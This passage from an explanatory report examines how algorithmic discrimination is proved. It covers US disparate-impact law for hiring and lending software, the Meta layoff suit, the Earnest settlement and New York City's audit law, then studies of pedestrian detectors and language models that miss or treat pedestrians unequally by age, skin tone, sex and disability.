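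The most demanding statement on causation comes from a U.S. Supreme Court housing case, *Texas Dept. of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015). A Dallas non-profit alleged that Texas approved too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in mostly white suburbs. The Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, but that a statistical disparity is not enough. The plaintiff must point to a policy of the defendant that causes the disparity, which the Court called "a robust causality requirement". A single decision about where to put one building may not be a policy. The plaintiff may also be unable to show causation if federal law left the defendant little choice. The Court feared that if statistics were enough, defendants would be liable for disparities they did not create and would use racial quotas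 to protect themselves. When the case went back to the trial court, the non-profit lost because it had not identified a specific policy that caused the disparity.

Lower courts have applied the robust causality requirement in different ways. Morris-Sammons argues in *Pleading for Housing Justice* (2025) that it has led judges to disregard the history of segregation when they decide what caused a disparity. Lenders complain that some courts do not apply it at all. According to Orrick's *U.S. Supreme Court denies certiorari in discrimination case* (2026), the losing side in a mortgage case told the Supreme Court that the federal appeals court in New York had treated robust causality as non-binding. The Court declined to hear the case in January 2026, without ruling on who was right.

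Software should make causation easier to prove than it was in Dallas, because it applies one rule to every applicant and anyone with access can rerun it. Suppose the applicant's expert finds that the program deducts eight points for any break in employment of more than six months. The expert removes the deduction, rescores the same 2,000 applications, and finds that 305 men and 280 women now reach 60. The gap falls from 90 people to 25, so the deduction accounts for 65 of the 90. The rest comes from other inputs, such as years of experience. Our applicant, who lost eight points for the two years she spent caring for her father, would have scored 63 without the deduction.

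The company can still argue that it did not cause the unequal career breaks. But in *Griggs*, the Supreme Court required Duke Power to justify a diploma rule that led to unequal job opportunities because North Carolina's schools were unequal, even though Duke Power had not caused that inequality. The Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion supports the company's argument, but *Griggs* remains the law.

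### Whether the score predicts good work

The company must now prove that its score is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Title VII permits an employer to act on a "professionally developed ability test" if the employer does not design, intend or use it to discriminate. *Griggs* limited that protection to job-related tests, so a vendor's reputation will not help the company.

The Guidelines accept three kinds of study. A criterion-related study uses data to show that scores correlate with important parts of job performance. A content study shows that the test samples the work itself, as when a test for dispatchers has them plan a set of routes on a deadline. A construct study shows that the test measures a trait, such as numerical reasoning, and that the trait matters for success in the job. For a model that combines hundreds of inputs, a criterion-related study is the natural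 choice, because inputs such as a career break are not samples of a dispatcher's work.

The company's program learned from supervisors' ratings of existing dispatchers. The company uses it to score its 400 current dispatchers and finds that the scores have a correlation of 0.31 with those ratings. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, so 0.31 is modest, but with 400 people it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

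The company's evidence is weak because it shows only that the program predicts supervisors' ratings. Suppose that 200 of the dispatchers are men and 200 are women, and that 120 of each do the job well. The supervisors rate 120 of the men as good but only 90 of the women. A program that reproduced these ratings exactly would be perfectly accurate by the company's measure, but it would have an impact ratio of 0.75 and would reject at least 30 women who do the job well.

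In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected a study that a paper mill had used to defend its employment tests. The study compared test scores with supervisors' rankings of their workers. The supervisors were asked only which of two employees was better, and the Court could not tell what standard they had used. The Court also objected that the study mostly covered experienced workers in senior posts, while the tests were for new workers. A company that trains its model on ratings has the same two problems, because the standard behind the ratings may be unclear and the company has no performance data on the people it rejected.

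The remedy is to measure the work without relying on supervisors' opinions. The company records how many of each dispatcher's loads leave on time, and the score's correlation with that measure is 0.24. A judge might well accept this as validation, although on-time departures could also be biased if managers give women the harder routes. Lenders have a better label, because a borrower either repays or does not, but they too observe the outcome only for the people they approved.

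The cut-off also needs a justification. Under the Guidelines, evidence that supports a pass mark may not support ranking people by their exact scores, if ranking has a greater adverse impact. Courts disagree about how demanding a pass mark may be. In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), Philadelphia's transit police required applicants to run a mile and a half in twelve minutes, which most women could not do. The federal appeals court there held that a cut-off must measure the minimum qualifications for doing the job successfully. The police eventually won by showing that applicants who failed the run did much worse at standard police tasks. Other courts have accepted weaker justifications. In housing law, a landlord must be able to prove under *Inclusive Communities* that a policy is "necessary to achieve a valid interest", and the Court wanted judges to leave businesses room for practical choices.

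### Looking for a less discriminatory alternative

If the judge accepts the company's validation study, the applicant can still look for another way of choosing dispatchers. Duke Power's diploma rule had few alternatives to examine, but a trained model may have thousands because many inputs carry overlapping information. A training algorithm can produce models that rely on years of experience, the number of previous employers or the length of the last job, all with almost the same overall accuracy. But these models will make mistakes on different people, and the pass rates of men and women may also vary from model to model. Training that optimizes only average accuracy does not favor the model with the smaller gap between those rates.

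*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method for finding lending models with smaller disparities. The method searches for the model with the smallest gap between groups that still performs as well as the lender needs, measured by how often it rejects good borrowers or accepts bad ones. It either produces a better model than the lender's or proves that none of the same type exists. Tests on real consumer-finance data showed that common ways of building and using a model can leave disparities that the lender's needs do not require. For a claimant, the method has two limitations. It searches only linear models, which add up weighted inputs, so a failed search does not rule out a better model of another type. It also measures gaps in error rates, whereas courts usually start from approval rates.

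In our example, the applicant's expert proposes the simplest alternative, the same program without the deduction for career breaks. It would pass 585 people at a cut-off of 60, more than the recruiter now reads, so the expert raises the cut-off to 62 to bring the total back to 510.

| | Current program, cut-off 60 | No deduction for breaks, cut-off 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Men passed | 300 | 268 |
| Women passed | 210 | 242 |
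| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| z | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| Correlation with supervisors' ratings | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Correlation with on-time departures | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The second model is slightly worse for the company if performance is measured by supervisors' ratings, because supervisors mark down people who have taken breaks and the deduction helps predict those lower ratings. It is no worse if performance is measured by on-time departures, since a difference of 0.01 is too small to be meaningful with 400 people. A court that lets the company use its supervisors' opinions as the standard will therefore have largely decided the third step too.

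The Guidelines call for the employer itself to look for suitable alternatives as part of any validity study and, where two procedures are "substantially equally valid", to use the one with less adverse impact. Some cases could come out differently under the Office of Legal Counsel's stricter test, which counts an alternative's cost. Suppose the applicant had proposed keeping the current program and lowering the cut-off to 55, which passes 480 men and 400 women. The impact ratio rises to 0.83, but the recruiter has 370 more applications to read. At ten minutes each, that is about 62 hours a year, a small but real cost for a large company.

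It is also unclear when an employer "refuses" an alternative. If the applicant's expert develops the second model after two years of litigation, the company can argue that nobody offered it in time. The Boston police case was eventually decided at this step. In 2016 the appeals court accepted that the hair test was job-related but held that a jury could find that the city had refused the alternative of following a positive hair test with a series of urine tests. A company that built several models during development and chose the one with the wider gap is in a worse position, because it already had the alternative. The EEOC's 2023 guidance warned of liability in that situation.

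Claimants and companies can both overestimate how much a model found in this search would narrow the gap in pass rates. If they test a hundred models on one set of applicants and pick the one with the smallest gap, that gap will be small partly by chance and will tend to widen on next year's applicants. A sensible check is to choose the model using one set of applications and report its pass rates on another.

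### The objection that the fairer model discriminates against men

Thirty-two fewer men pass under the second model. One man who no longer passes scored 61, below the new cut-off of 62, and has never had a career break. He could argue that sex was a motivating factor in his rejection because the company chose this model for passing more women. Title VII also provides that it does not require an employer to give any group preferential treatment because of a numerical imbalance. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion supports this kind of objection.

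The company can reply with good reason that the second model does not use anyone's sex and gives men and women with a two-year break the same score. The man had no right to have other people lose points for something that did not predict how well they would dispatch. Congress also wrote the third step into Title VII, and it would be strange if an employer broke the statute by doing what that step requires. *Ricci* allows an employer to choose a fair test before anyone takes it, so the company should use the new model for next year's applicants and leave this year's list unchanged.

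The reply is weaker for other methods of reaching the same numbers. The 1991 Act's ban on adding points to women's scores also covers separate cut-offs, such as 60 for men and 55 for women. In a common technique that falls between separate cut-offs and removing a useless input, the training algorithm uses past applicants' sex to adjust the weights until the gap shrinks, but the finished model does not receive a new applicant's sex. Courts have not settled whether this is careful test design or a way to "otherwise alter the results" of a test on the basis of sex, which the same provision forbids. An employer is safest when it has a reason for the change that would hold even if the pass rates had stayed the same, such as evidence that the old input was unrelated to the work.

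### Getting access to the model

The applicant needs more access at each step. For the first, she needs only the outcome and sex of each applicant, a spreadsheet of 2,000 rows. If the company never kept those records, the Guidelines let federal agencies infer adverse impact when women are also underrepresented in the job, though few agencies are now likely to use that power. At the second step, the company bears the burden and must produce its own study. At the third, she needs the model itself, or enough of its training data for an expert to build an alternative model. A judge can order the company to let her expert examine the model under a confidentiality order, but only once a case is under way and only if the company controls the software.

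Twenty-six Meta employees faced the most basic form of this problem in July 2026 because they could not prove that software had made the layoff decisions. Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta’s Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions* (2026) describes their suit, filed on 13 July in federal court in California. Meta had announced in May that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. The plaintiffs had all taken or sought protected leave, or sought an accommodation for a disability, in the previous two years. They allege that Meta relied on AI systems that scored people's keystrokes, emails, documents and use of AI tools, and that nobody adjusted the scores for time away.

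An employee who takes twelve weeks of leave and otherwise works at the same pace as her colleagues will produce 40 weeks of activity in a 52-week year, so any score that adds up activity will be 23% lower. The plaintiffs sued under several laws, and the Family and Medical Leave Act best suits their allegation about leave because it forbids an employer to count protected leave against someone. That claim doesn't require a comparison of groups, but it does require proof that the scores influenced the layoffs.

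Judge William Orrick refused on 17 July to block the layoffs. *Wave of the Future* (Black, 2026) reports that he found the plaintiffs lacked evidence of how Meta had used AI because they "were not in the rooms where it happened". Meta said that people had made every decision, and Orrick had no evidence to the contrary. He did order Meta to explain how and why it had selected four plaintiffs on work visas it had sponsored, because they had sixty days to find new work or face removal from the country, according to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*. At a hearing on 24 August, he said that the group was unlikely to win an injunction, according to *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026). He suggested that they pursue their request for an independent audit of the layoffs in arbitration.

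Arbitration is a poor setting for a disparate-impact claim. The plaintiffs had signed agreements to resolve disputes individually and in private, as most American workers have, according to Wiessner in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you...*. Each of the 26 would need statistics on thousands of colleagues to prove their case, and could not share them with the others. Wiessner's sources cite this difficulty as one reason the expected wave of lawsuits over AI at work has not arrived. Workday is an exception partly because it has no arbitration agreements with the people who apply through its software.

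The impact ratio also needs care when applied to layoffs. Suppose a firm of 10,000 lays off 1,000 people, including 150 of its 1,000 disabled employees and 850 of the other 9,000. Disabled employees keep their jobs at a rate of 85% and the others at about 91%, a comfortable ratio of 0.94. But disabled employees lose their jobs 1.6 times as often, and the z-score for the difference is about 5.6.

### Whether a company must hand over its own tests

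A company that has tested its model for unequal effects holds the best evidence of those effects. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule protects material that lawyers prepare for litigation. A magistrate judge applied these protections to Workday's bias tests in May 2026. Neither protection covers the underlying facts, under *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). If the logistics company's lawyers commission a test that finds an impact ratio of 0.70, the company may be able to withhold the report, but not the records of who applied and who passed. The applicant's expert can calculate the ratio from those records.

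A company usually cannot rely on a test in its defence and keep the details secret. This is a problem in California, where the quality and results of bias testing count in deciding a claim or a defence. Many firms therefore treat routine monitoring as an ordinary business record, which they can show to a court, and ask lawyers to direct the investigation when something looks wrong. The arrangement is legitimate, but it gives firms an incentive to classify bad results as legal advice to keep them secret, and a judge may look at who really asked for a test and why.

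Congress gave lenders a privilege for self-tests under both ECOA and the Fair Housing Act, if they correct any likely violation they find. The privilege is nearly useless for a bank's loan model because Regulation B limits it to tests that create information the lender could not get from its own loan files, such as sending people to pose as borrowers. A statistical analysis of past applications does not qualify.

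### What Massachusetts required of Earnest

Government investigators can get further than private plaintiffs. Massachusetts used its consumer protection law to investigate Earnest, a student loan company, and settled with it for $2.5 million in July 2025 (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The state alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact and that this failure was itself an unfair practice. Earnest denies the allegations.

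The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* alleges conduct that would have carried a biased label from one loan product into another. Earnest's model for refinancing student loans allegedly began as a scorecard whose inputs and weights people chose because they expected them to predict default. Until 2018, underwriters could also override its recommendations, with no written policy on when to do so, and could offer a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm. Earnest then designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate the earlier decisions. If that is true, a validation study finding that the second model matched the first would not have shown that it predicted repayment.

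One input was the cohort default rate, the average rate at which a college's former students default. Until September 2017, applicants from colleges with high rates got lower scores, regardless of their own finances. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. A lender would find the input easy to defend at the second step, because default rates do vary between colleges. The stronger argument against it comes at the third step, where the question would be whether the applicant's own income and debts predict repayment just as well.

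Earnest agreed to stop using both that rate and school rankings, and to drop a rule that automatically refused applicants without at least a green card. It must test its models for unequal effects every year and whenever it changes one, and keep the inputs, prediction and outcome for each application for four years. It must also report to the state annually for three years after its first report, and supply raw data on Massachusetts borrowers on request. A private claimant would need these records for all three steps, but here they go to the Attorney General. The CFPB's 2026 change to Regulation B weakens the federal part of the state's theory, but the duties to test and report come from the settlement and do not depend on that theory.

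### New York City's published audits

New York City has tried to make some of this evidence public before anyone sues. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring and promotion. Employers that use such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 may keep using the tool, but the published ratio gives rejected applicants much of the evidence they need for the first step of a disparate-impact claim.

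A published ratio can also mislead. When a tool produces a score, the audit required by the city's rules compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 510 men and 490 women are in the top half of the logistics company's 2,000 applicants. The audit would report a ratio of 0.96, even though the ratio is 0.70 at the cut-off the company uses.

Few employers have published audit reports. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found reports from 18 of them. Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for every audit up to November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, although according to an industry report, over 98% of those companies use some kind of hiring software. Much of that software may fall outside the law, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does.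 The law may also have discouraged some firms from using the tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

The city has done little to find out which explanation applies. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* (2026), and the city had received only two complaints in two years. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to improve.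 Until it does, a rejected applicant who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell whether the employer broke the law, stopped using the software or decided that the law did not apply.

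## Testing whether a vehicle detects some pedestrians less well

The woman who applied to be a dispatcher could compare pass rates because the logistics company had a list of everyone who applied. There is no such list of the pedestrians a driverless taxi failed to detect, so researchers have people draw a box around each pedestrian in street photographs and record which group that person seems to belong to. They then run the detector on the same photographs and calculate its miss rate for each group, usually under the 50% overlap rule. They can compare two miss rates with the same z-test that the applicant's expert would run on pass rates.

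The labels come from appearance alone. An annotator can usually tell a child from an adult, but many disabilities do not show in a photograph. Li and colleagues had two annotators work separately and a third person settle their disagreements. They left out anyone less than 50 pixels tall or largely hidden. This made the labels more reliable, but it removed distant and largely hidden pedestrians, who are the hardest to detect.

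A gap in detection rates between groups may also come from the scenes they appear in. If the children in a dataset mostly appear at dusk, the detector may be missing them because of the light. Researchers therefore compare people in similar conditions, but they have to choose those conditions carefully. A 1.3-metre child 30 metres away looks as tall in the image as a 1.75-metre adult about 40 metres away. Comparing only children and adults of the same height in pixels means comparing nearer children with farther adults, and may show no gap. That result would help explain why the detector misses children, but a taxi that meets a child and an adult at the same distance would still detect the child less often. To assess safety, researchers should match people by distance and light, but not by size.

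### The 2019 study of skin tone

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) tested pedestrian detection on driving photographs from New York and the San Francisco area. The researchers sorted pedestrians into lighter-skinned (types 1 to 3) and darker-skinned (types 4 to 6) groups using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to predict how easily skin burns. Annotators could not agree on the skin type of pedestrians who appeared small, so the team kept only those who filled at least 10,000 pixels. That left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people.

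The team measured average precision, a score out of 100 that rises as a detector finds more of the people present and gives fewer false alarms. Across eight detectors, the average score was 67.1 for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 for darker-skinned people when a box had to overlap the true one by 75%. At the usual overlap threshold of 50%, the scores were 92.0 and 91.4. The detectors were finding both groups about equally often but drawing less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. An inaccurate box can matter because a vehicle may use it to judge where someone is standing.

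The gap remained when the team excluded partly hidden people, so hidden bodies did not explain it. Darkness did not explain it either, although the night photographs included only 15 darker-skinned people. Training seems to have been part of the cause. When the team tripled the weight of each darker-skinned person in training one of the detectors, its strict score rose from 53.5 to 58.3 for darker-skinned people and from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter-skinned people, which narrowed the gap from 6.3 to 5.1 points.

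The sample was too small to settle the question. Wilson and colleagues calculated that a score based on 100 people could be wrong by 17 points, more than the 11-point gap they found. They would have needed about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people to confirm a gap of five points. The detectors they tested date from 2015 to 2018, so the study now matters mainly as history and for its labels, which later researchers reused.

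### Eight detectors and 8,311 photographs

Li and colleagues tested eight detectors on 8,311 photographs from European and American streets. Four were general detectors, which also recognise cars and traffic lights, and four recognised only pedestrians. They used 20,115 labels for age, 16,070 for gender and 3,513 for skin tone. The table gives the share of each group that each detector missed.

| Detector | Adults | Children | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Men at night | Women at night |
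|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX (general) | 12.6% | 42.5% | 5.2% | 3.8% | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| RetinaNet (general) | 14.4% | 44.3% | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.0% | 15.5% |
| Faster R-CNN (general) | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.9% | 3.3% | 4.4% | 6.1% |
| Cascade R-CNN (general) | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2% | 3.0% | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| ALFNet (pedestrian) | 36.6% | 53.5% | 42.6% | 44.0% | 57.3% | 63.4% |
| CSP (pedestrian) | 37.7% | 50.4% | 61.4% | 64.8% | 61.6% | 67.1% |
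| MGAN (pedestrian) | 33.6% | 46.5% | 52.9% | 54.9% | 47.6% | 47.8% |
| PRNet (pedestrian) | 44.7% | 61.3% | 59.7% | 59.4% | 67.6% | 72.3% |
| Average | 23.75% | 43.89% | 30.15% | 29.71% | 33.20% | 36.57% |

The gap between children and adults is the strongest result. Every detector missed children more often than adults, and the difference was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and photograph collection. Because adults greatly outnumbered children, the team repeated the test with random samples of the adults, some as small as a fifth of the total, and the gap hardly changed. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to size, since the detectors also tended to miss people who appeared small in the photographs.

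The detectors behind these averages differed widely. Faster R-CNN missed 26% of children and about 5% of adults, while PRNet missed 61% of children and 45% of adults. Better detectors did not have more equal miss rates for children and adults. Faster R-CNN missed children five times as often as adults, while PRNet missed them 1.4 times as often.

Some of the results for particular conditions are based on few children. At night the average miss rate was 63.20% for children and 37.72% for adults, compared with 41.25% and 18.80% by day, but only about 71 of the 591 children appear in night photographs. The average age gap was similar in the rain (21.6 percentage points) and in dry weather (21.3). Three of the four pedestrian detectors no longer had a statistically significant gap in the rain, but this is weak evidence that rain makes detection fairer, because the rainy photographs seem to include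 only about 20 children, too few for most gaps of that size to reach significance.

By day, the detectors missed men and women at almost the same rate. At night, all eight missed more women, and the difference was significant for six of them. *No, Waymos aren't racist*, a May 2026 article in The Argument, suggests that this is probably chance, because the team ran many tests without adjusting for their number. The agreement among the eight detectors doesn't rule out chance, because they all processed the same photographs, and a few women in dark coats could have raised all eight miss rates. Testing the detectors on a new set of night photographs would show whether the gap is real.

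### The press release and the revised paper

Many people know this study for a result that the revised paper no longer contains. The first version was titled *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, and King's College London publicized its findings in August 2023 in a press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023). According to the release, detection was just over 7.5% more accurate for light-skinned pedestrians, and the bias grew in low light. In the first version, the average detector missed 31.05% of lighter-skinned and 38.58% of darker-skinned people. In the revised paper, the figures are 30.15% and 29.71%, and the difference is not statistically significant. At night, detectors in the revised paper missed a slightly higher share of lighter-skinned people (47.17%) than of darker-skinned people (44.01%).

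The Argument's writer compared the two versions and thinks the team removed the problem by switching to a better image configuration. That may be part of the answer, but it does not explain why the miss rate fell by 8.9 points for darker-skinned people and only 0.9 points for lighter-skinned people, since a general improvement in image processing should have helped both. The later figures are the ones to cite because they replaced the earlier ones, but the reason for the change remains uncertain.

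In 2026, after the revision, The Atlantic repeated the claim that autonomous vehicles are less able to detect people of colour. It relied on a statement by the Union of Concerned Scientists that linked to no studies. A lawyer who put the 2023 figure in a complaint would have to explain why the same researchers no longer report it.

The revised average combines opposite results, so skin tone may still matter for individual detectors. RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often, while ALFNet, CSP and MGAN missed darker-skinned people slightly more often, and these differences largely cancel out. The two studies also provide less evidence than two separate samples would, because the 3,513 people in the skin-tone test match, in number and in the split between groups, the ones Wilson and colleagues had labelled in their training photographs.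 Only 789 of the 3,513 had darker skin.

### Distance, fog and the position of the body

*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024) first tested DETR, a newer type of detector, on real photographs and got contradictory results on skin tone. Across the whole collection, DETR detected lighter-skinned people more reliably. When the researchers removed photographs that showed people of different skin tones together, it detected darker-skinned people better on most measures. Because the results reversed when the sample changed, they are weak evidence about the detector. In a simulator, by contrast, researchers can change one thing at a time.

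The team then used a driving simulator, in which every pedestrian in a run was the same figure and only the figure or the weather changed between runs. Gender and skin tone made little difference, although the team had only one figure for each skin tone, and clothes covered most of the skin. Small figures, such as children, were detected less often. The largest difference in average recall (the share of pedestrians found) between body sizes was 9.45 points in clear weather and 4.95 points in the thickest fog. The gap probably narrowed because fog made everyone harder to detect.

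Pathiraja and colleagues also found that the size gap disappeared for pedestrians close to the vehicle. Detecting a child as reliably as an adult at that range helps only if the vehicle still has room to stop. A taxi travelling at 40 kilometres an hour needs about nine metres of hard braking to stop on a dry road, plus the distance it covers before it starts to brake.

Posture also affects detection. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, using software to work out each person's posture from marked points on the body. On average, the miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people standing with straight, parallel legs than for people in a walking stance. It was 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side, as those crossing in front of a car usually are, than for people seen from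 behind, and 3.0 points higher than for people facing the car. Hiding a hip, knee or ankle raised the miss rate by an average of 21.1 points, while hiding part of the head raised it by 4.7. The posture gaps kept the same direction when the team repeated the test with larger images only.

Posture may act as a proxy for a protected trait, much as a postcode can in a hiring program. Older people may stand still for longer at the kerb, and a wheelchair changes the outline of the lower body, where these detectors seem to get much of their information. Nobody has shown either effect in these data, because the photographs do not record who was old or disabled.

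In the same study, the detector YOLOv12-X missed 5.5% of pedestrians when the researchers counted every detection, however uncertain, and 51.3% when they counted only those with a confidence score of at least 0.75. A miss rate therefore describes a vehicle only if the tester uses the vehicle's own confidence threshold.

### Wheelchair users

Few existing photographs are suitable for measuring how often a detector misses wheelchair users. In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) note that widely used datasets filmed from vehicles, including Waymo's, do not distinguish pedestrians who use mobility aids. They filmed their own dataset, which has more than 28,000 labelled images of people using wheelchairs, walkers and canes.

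Liu and colleagues recorded graduate students acting as users of mobility aids, with a camera on a pole four metres above a university car park, so their results do not show what a vehicle would detect. They also trained the seven detectors on these images before testing them, and a detector scored lower if it mistook a person with a cane for one without. The best average score, 49.5 out of 100, therefore reflects confusion between categories as well as missed people. A carmaker could train on such images, but a wheelchair user who suspects that a particular vehicle detects her poorly still has no figure to cite.

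### Asking a language model whether to stop

A vehicle can detect a pedestrian perfectly and still treat her differently if the software that decides whether to stop responds to traits such as her race. Some researchers now build driving systems around general-purpose language models, which produce text or answer questions about images. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues tested such models for a bias found in human drivers (*LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, 2026). In one American study, Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than white pedestrians for drivers to let them cross.

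The team turned 3,157 real scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross into written descriptions and removed any mention of gender. They asked four models whether the car should stop, then asked again with one detail added, such as that the pedestrian was female, blind or Muslim. Since the rest of the description was identical, any change in the answer came from the added detail.

Qwen-3, a small model with eight billion parameters, chose to stop 92% of the time when the description did not mention gender, 61% of the time when the pedestrian was female, and 10% of the time when the pedestrian was described as paralysed. Llama-3.1 stopped for paralysed pedestrians 95% of the time and for every other disability description at least 99.6% of the time. GPT-4o, the largest model tested, had differences of about half a percentage point. The models may have stopped less often for paralysed pedestrians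 because they took "paralysed" to mean that the person could not cross at all, but the pedestrian was already described as about to cross.

The team also tested models on photographs, but these results are less reliable because no two scenes are identical. One model, Qwen-2.5-VL, stopped for 7% of the pedestrians it classified as having fair skin and none of those it classified as having dark skin. A model that stops for 7% of people trying to cross is unfit to drive, and its racial gap may reveal little about a competent system.

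These tests covered only one-word answers about text and still pictures, and the models are older and mostly much smaller than the best ones now available. The results do not show that any vehicle on the road behaves this way, but they indicate where to look in a vehicle that uses such a model. The models tended to favour stopping more often when the description left out personal traits, so a designer could remove those traits from the descriptions as a precaution. This takes deliberate effort, because the model that wrote the descriptions mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times without being asked to.

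### Research detectors and real vehicles

None of the photograph tests involved a carmaker's own software. Jie Zhang, one of the researchers in the King's College London study, argued in the 2023 press release that manufacturers usually build on the same open-source systems, so "we can be quite sure" that their software has the same bias. This is doubtful because manufacturers train those systems further. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained a general detector further on pedestrian photographs, the gap between standing and walking people fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points at the strictest setting, but the gap between side and back views rose from 7.7 to 11.5. A company's own training could shrink the age gap, enlarge it or create a different gap.

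Manufacturers can also reply that cameras are only one of the sensors. The Argument's writer makes this case for Waymo, whose taxis also carry lidar and radar, which the writer calls race-agnostic. The reply is persuasive for skin tone, because these sensors measure distance and movement, not colour. It is much weaker for age, as the writer accepts, because a small body also reflects less laser light and fewer radio waves. It does not apply to Tesla's robotaxis, which use only cameras. The writer doubts that Teslas have a racial gap, because good modern detectors seem not to have one, but Li and colleagues found an age gap in every camera-based detector they tested.

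Extra sensors also do not guarantee that a vehicle will correctly classify what they detect. In 2018 an Uber test car fitted with lidar and radar killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and its predictions of her path varied. People whose outlines are unusual in the training data, such as wheelchair users, may face the same risk even if the sensors always detect them.

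The other common reply is that vehicles track pedestrians over time. Suppose a vehicle takes ten images a second, and its detector misses 26% of children and 5% of adults in any one image, roughly Faster R-CNN's rates. If each miss were independent, the detector would miss a child in five images in a row, or half a second, about once in 840 times, and an adult about once in 3.2 million. Tracking would then make both failures rare, but it would greatly increase the child's risk relative to the adult's. The misses are not independent, because whatever makes a child hard to see in one image, such as her coat, is usually still there in the next. Her risk of being missed for half a second is therefore somewhere between one in 840 and about one in four, and tests on single photographs cannot narrow that range.

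Testers can also examine production vehicles. AAA, the American motoring association, tested the automatic emergency braking of 2024 and 2025 model-year cars on a closed course. The systems failed to detect an adult-sized dummy about 40% of the time after dark, according to Streetsblog's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025). These systems assist a human driver and are much simpler than a robotaxi's, but the test shows that a product on sale can have high miss rates. The results from research detectors therefore cannot be dismissed solely because those detectors are old.

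### What crash figures can show

Crash records avoid these questions about sensors because they count people who were hurt. An article in The Argument estimates that Waymo's taxis had driven 240 to 250 million miles by May 2026. Using the company's statistics, it reports that they had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It adds that this comparison probably favours Waymo, because its taxis rarely use motorways and mostly replace Uber and Lyft drivers, who crash less than average.

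Those figures are not broken down by the age, race or disability of the person hit, and a large overall improvement can be much smaller for some groups than for others. Suppose human drivers would have injured 100 pedestrians, 20 of them children, and the taxis injure eight, four of them children. Injuries to children have fallen by 80% and injuries to adults by 95%. Both groups are safer, but children now make up half of the injured instead of a fifth.

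Whether that counts as a harm to children depends on the comparison. The Argument's writer thinks the taxi should be compared with the human driver it replaces, and by that comparison children are better off. A parent may reasonably ask why the taxi protects her daughter less well than it protects her, particularly if better training data would fix the difference. Both comparisons are legitimate, and a company that publishes only the first has not answered the parent's question. Eight injuries would be too few to establish a pattern. If children still had a one-in-five share of the risk, at least four of the eight victims would be children about one time in 18 by chance.

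### Why the four-fifths rule passes a dangerous gap

Li and colleagues describe the four-fifths rule as a cornerstone of American law when they explain why group comparisons matter. The rule gives the wrong answer when applied to a safety system. Suppose a vehicle detects 99.9% of adults and 99.5% of children. The ratio of those rates is 0.996, far above the 0.80 benchmark, but the vehicle misses 0.5% of children and only 0.1% of adults, a fivefold difference. The pass rates in the Boston police hair test hid a fourfold difference in failures in the same way.

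Subtracting the rates also misleads. The gap here is 0.4 points, about the same as the trivial skin-tone gap in the revised paper, where both miss rates were near 30%. Dividing the miss rates reveals the fivefold difference, but that measure has its own fault, which the eight detectors illustrate:

| Detector | Children missed | Ratio of detection rates (children to adults) | Passes four-fifths? | Ratio of miss rates (children to adults) |
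|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 26.6% | 0.77 | No | 5.2 |
| MGAN | 46.5% | 0.81 | Yes | 1.4 |

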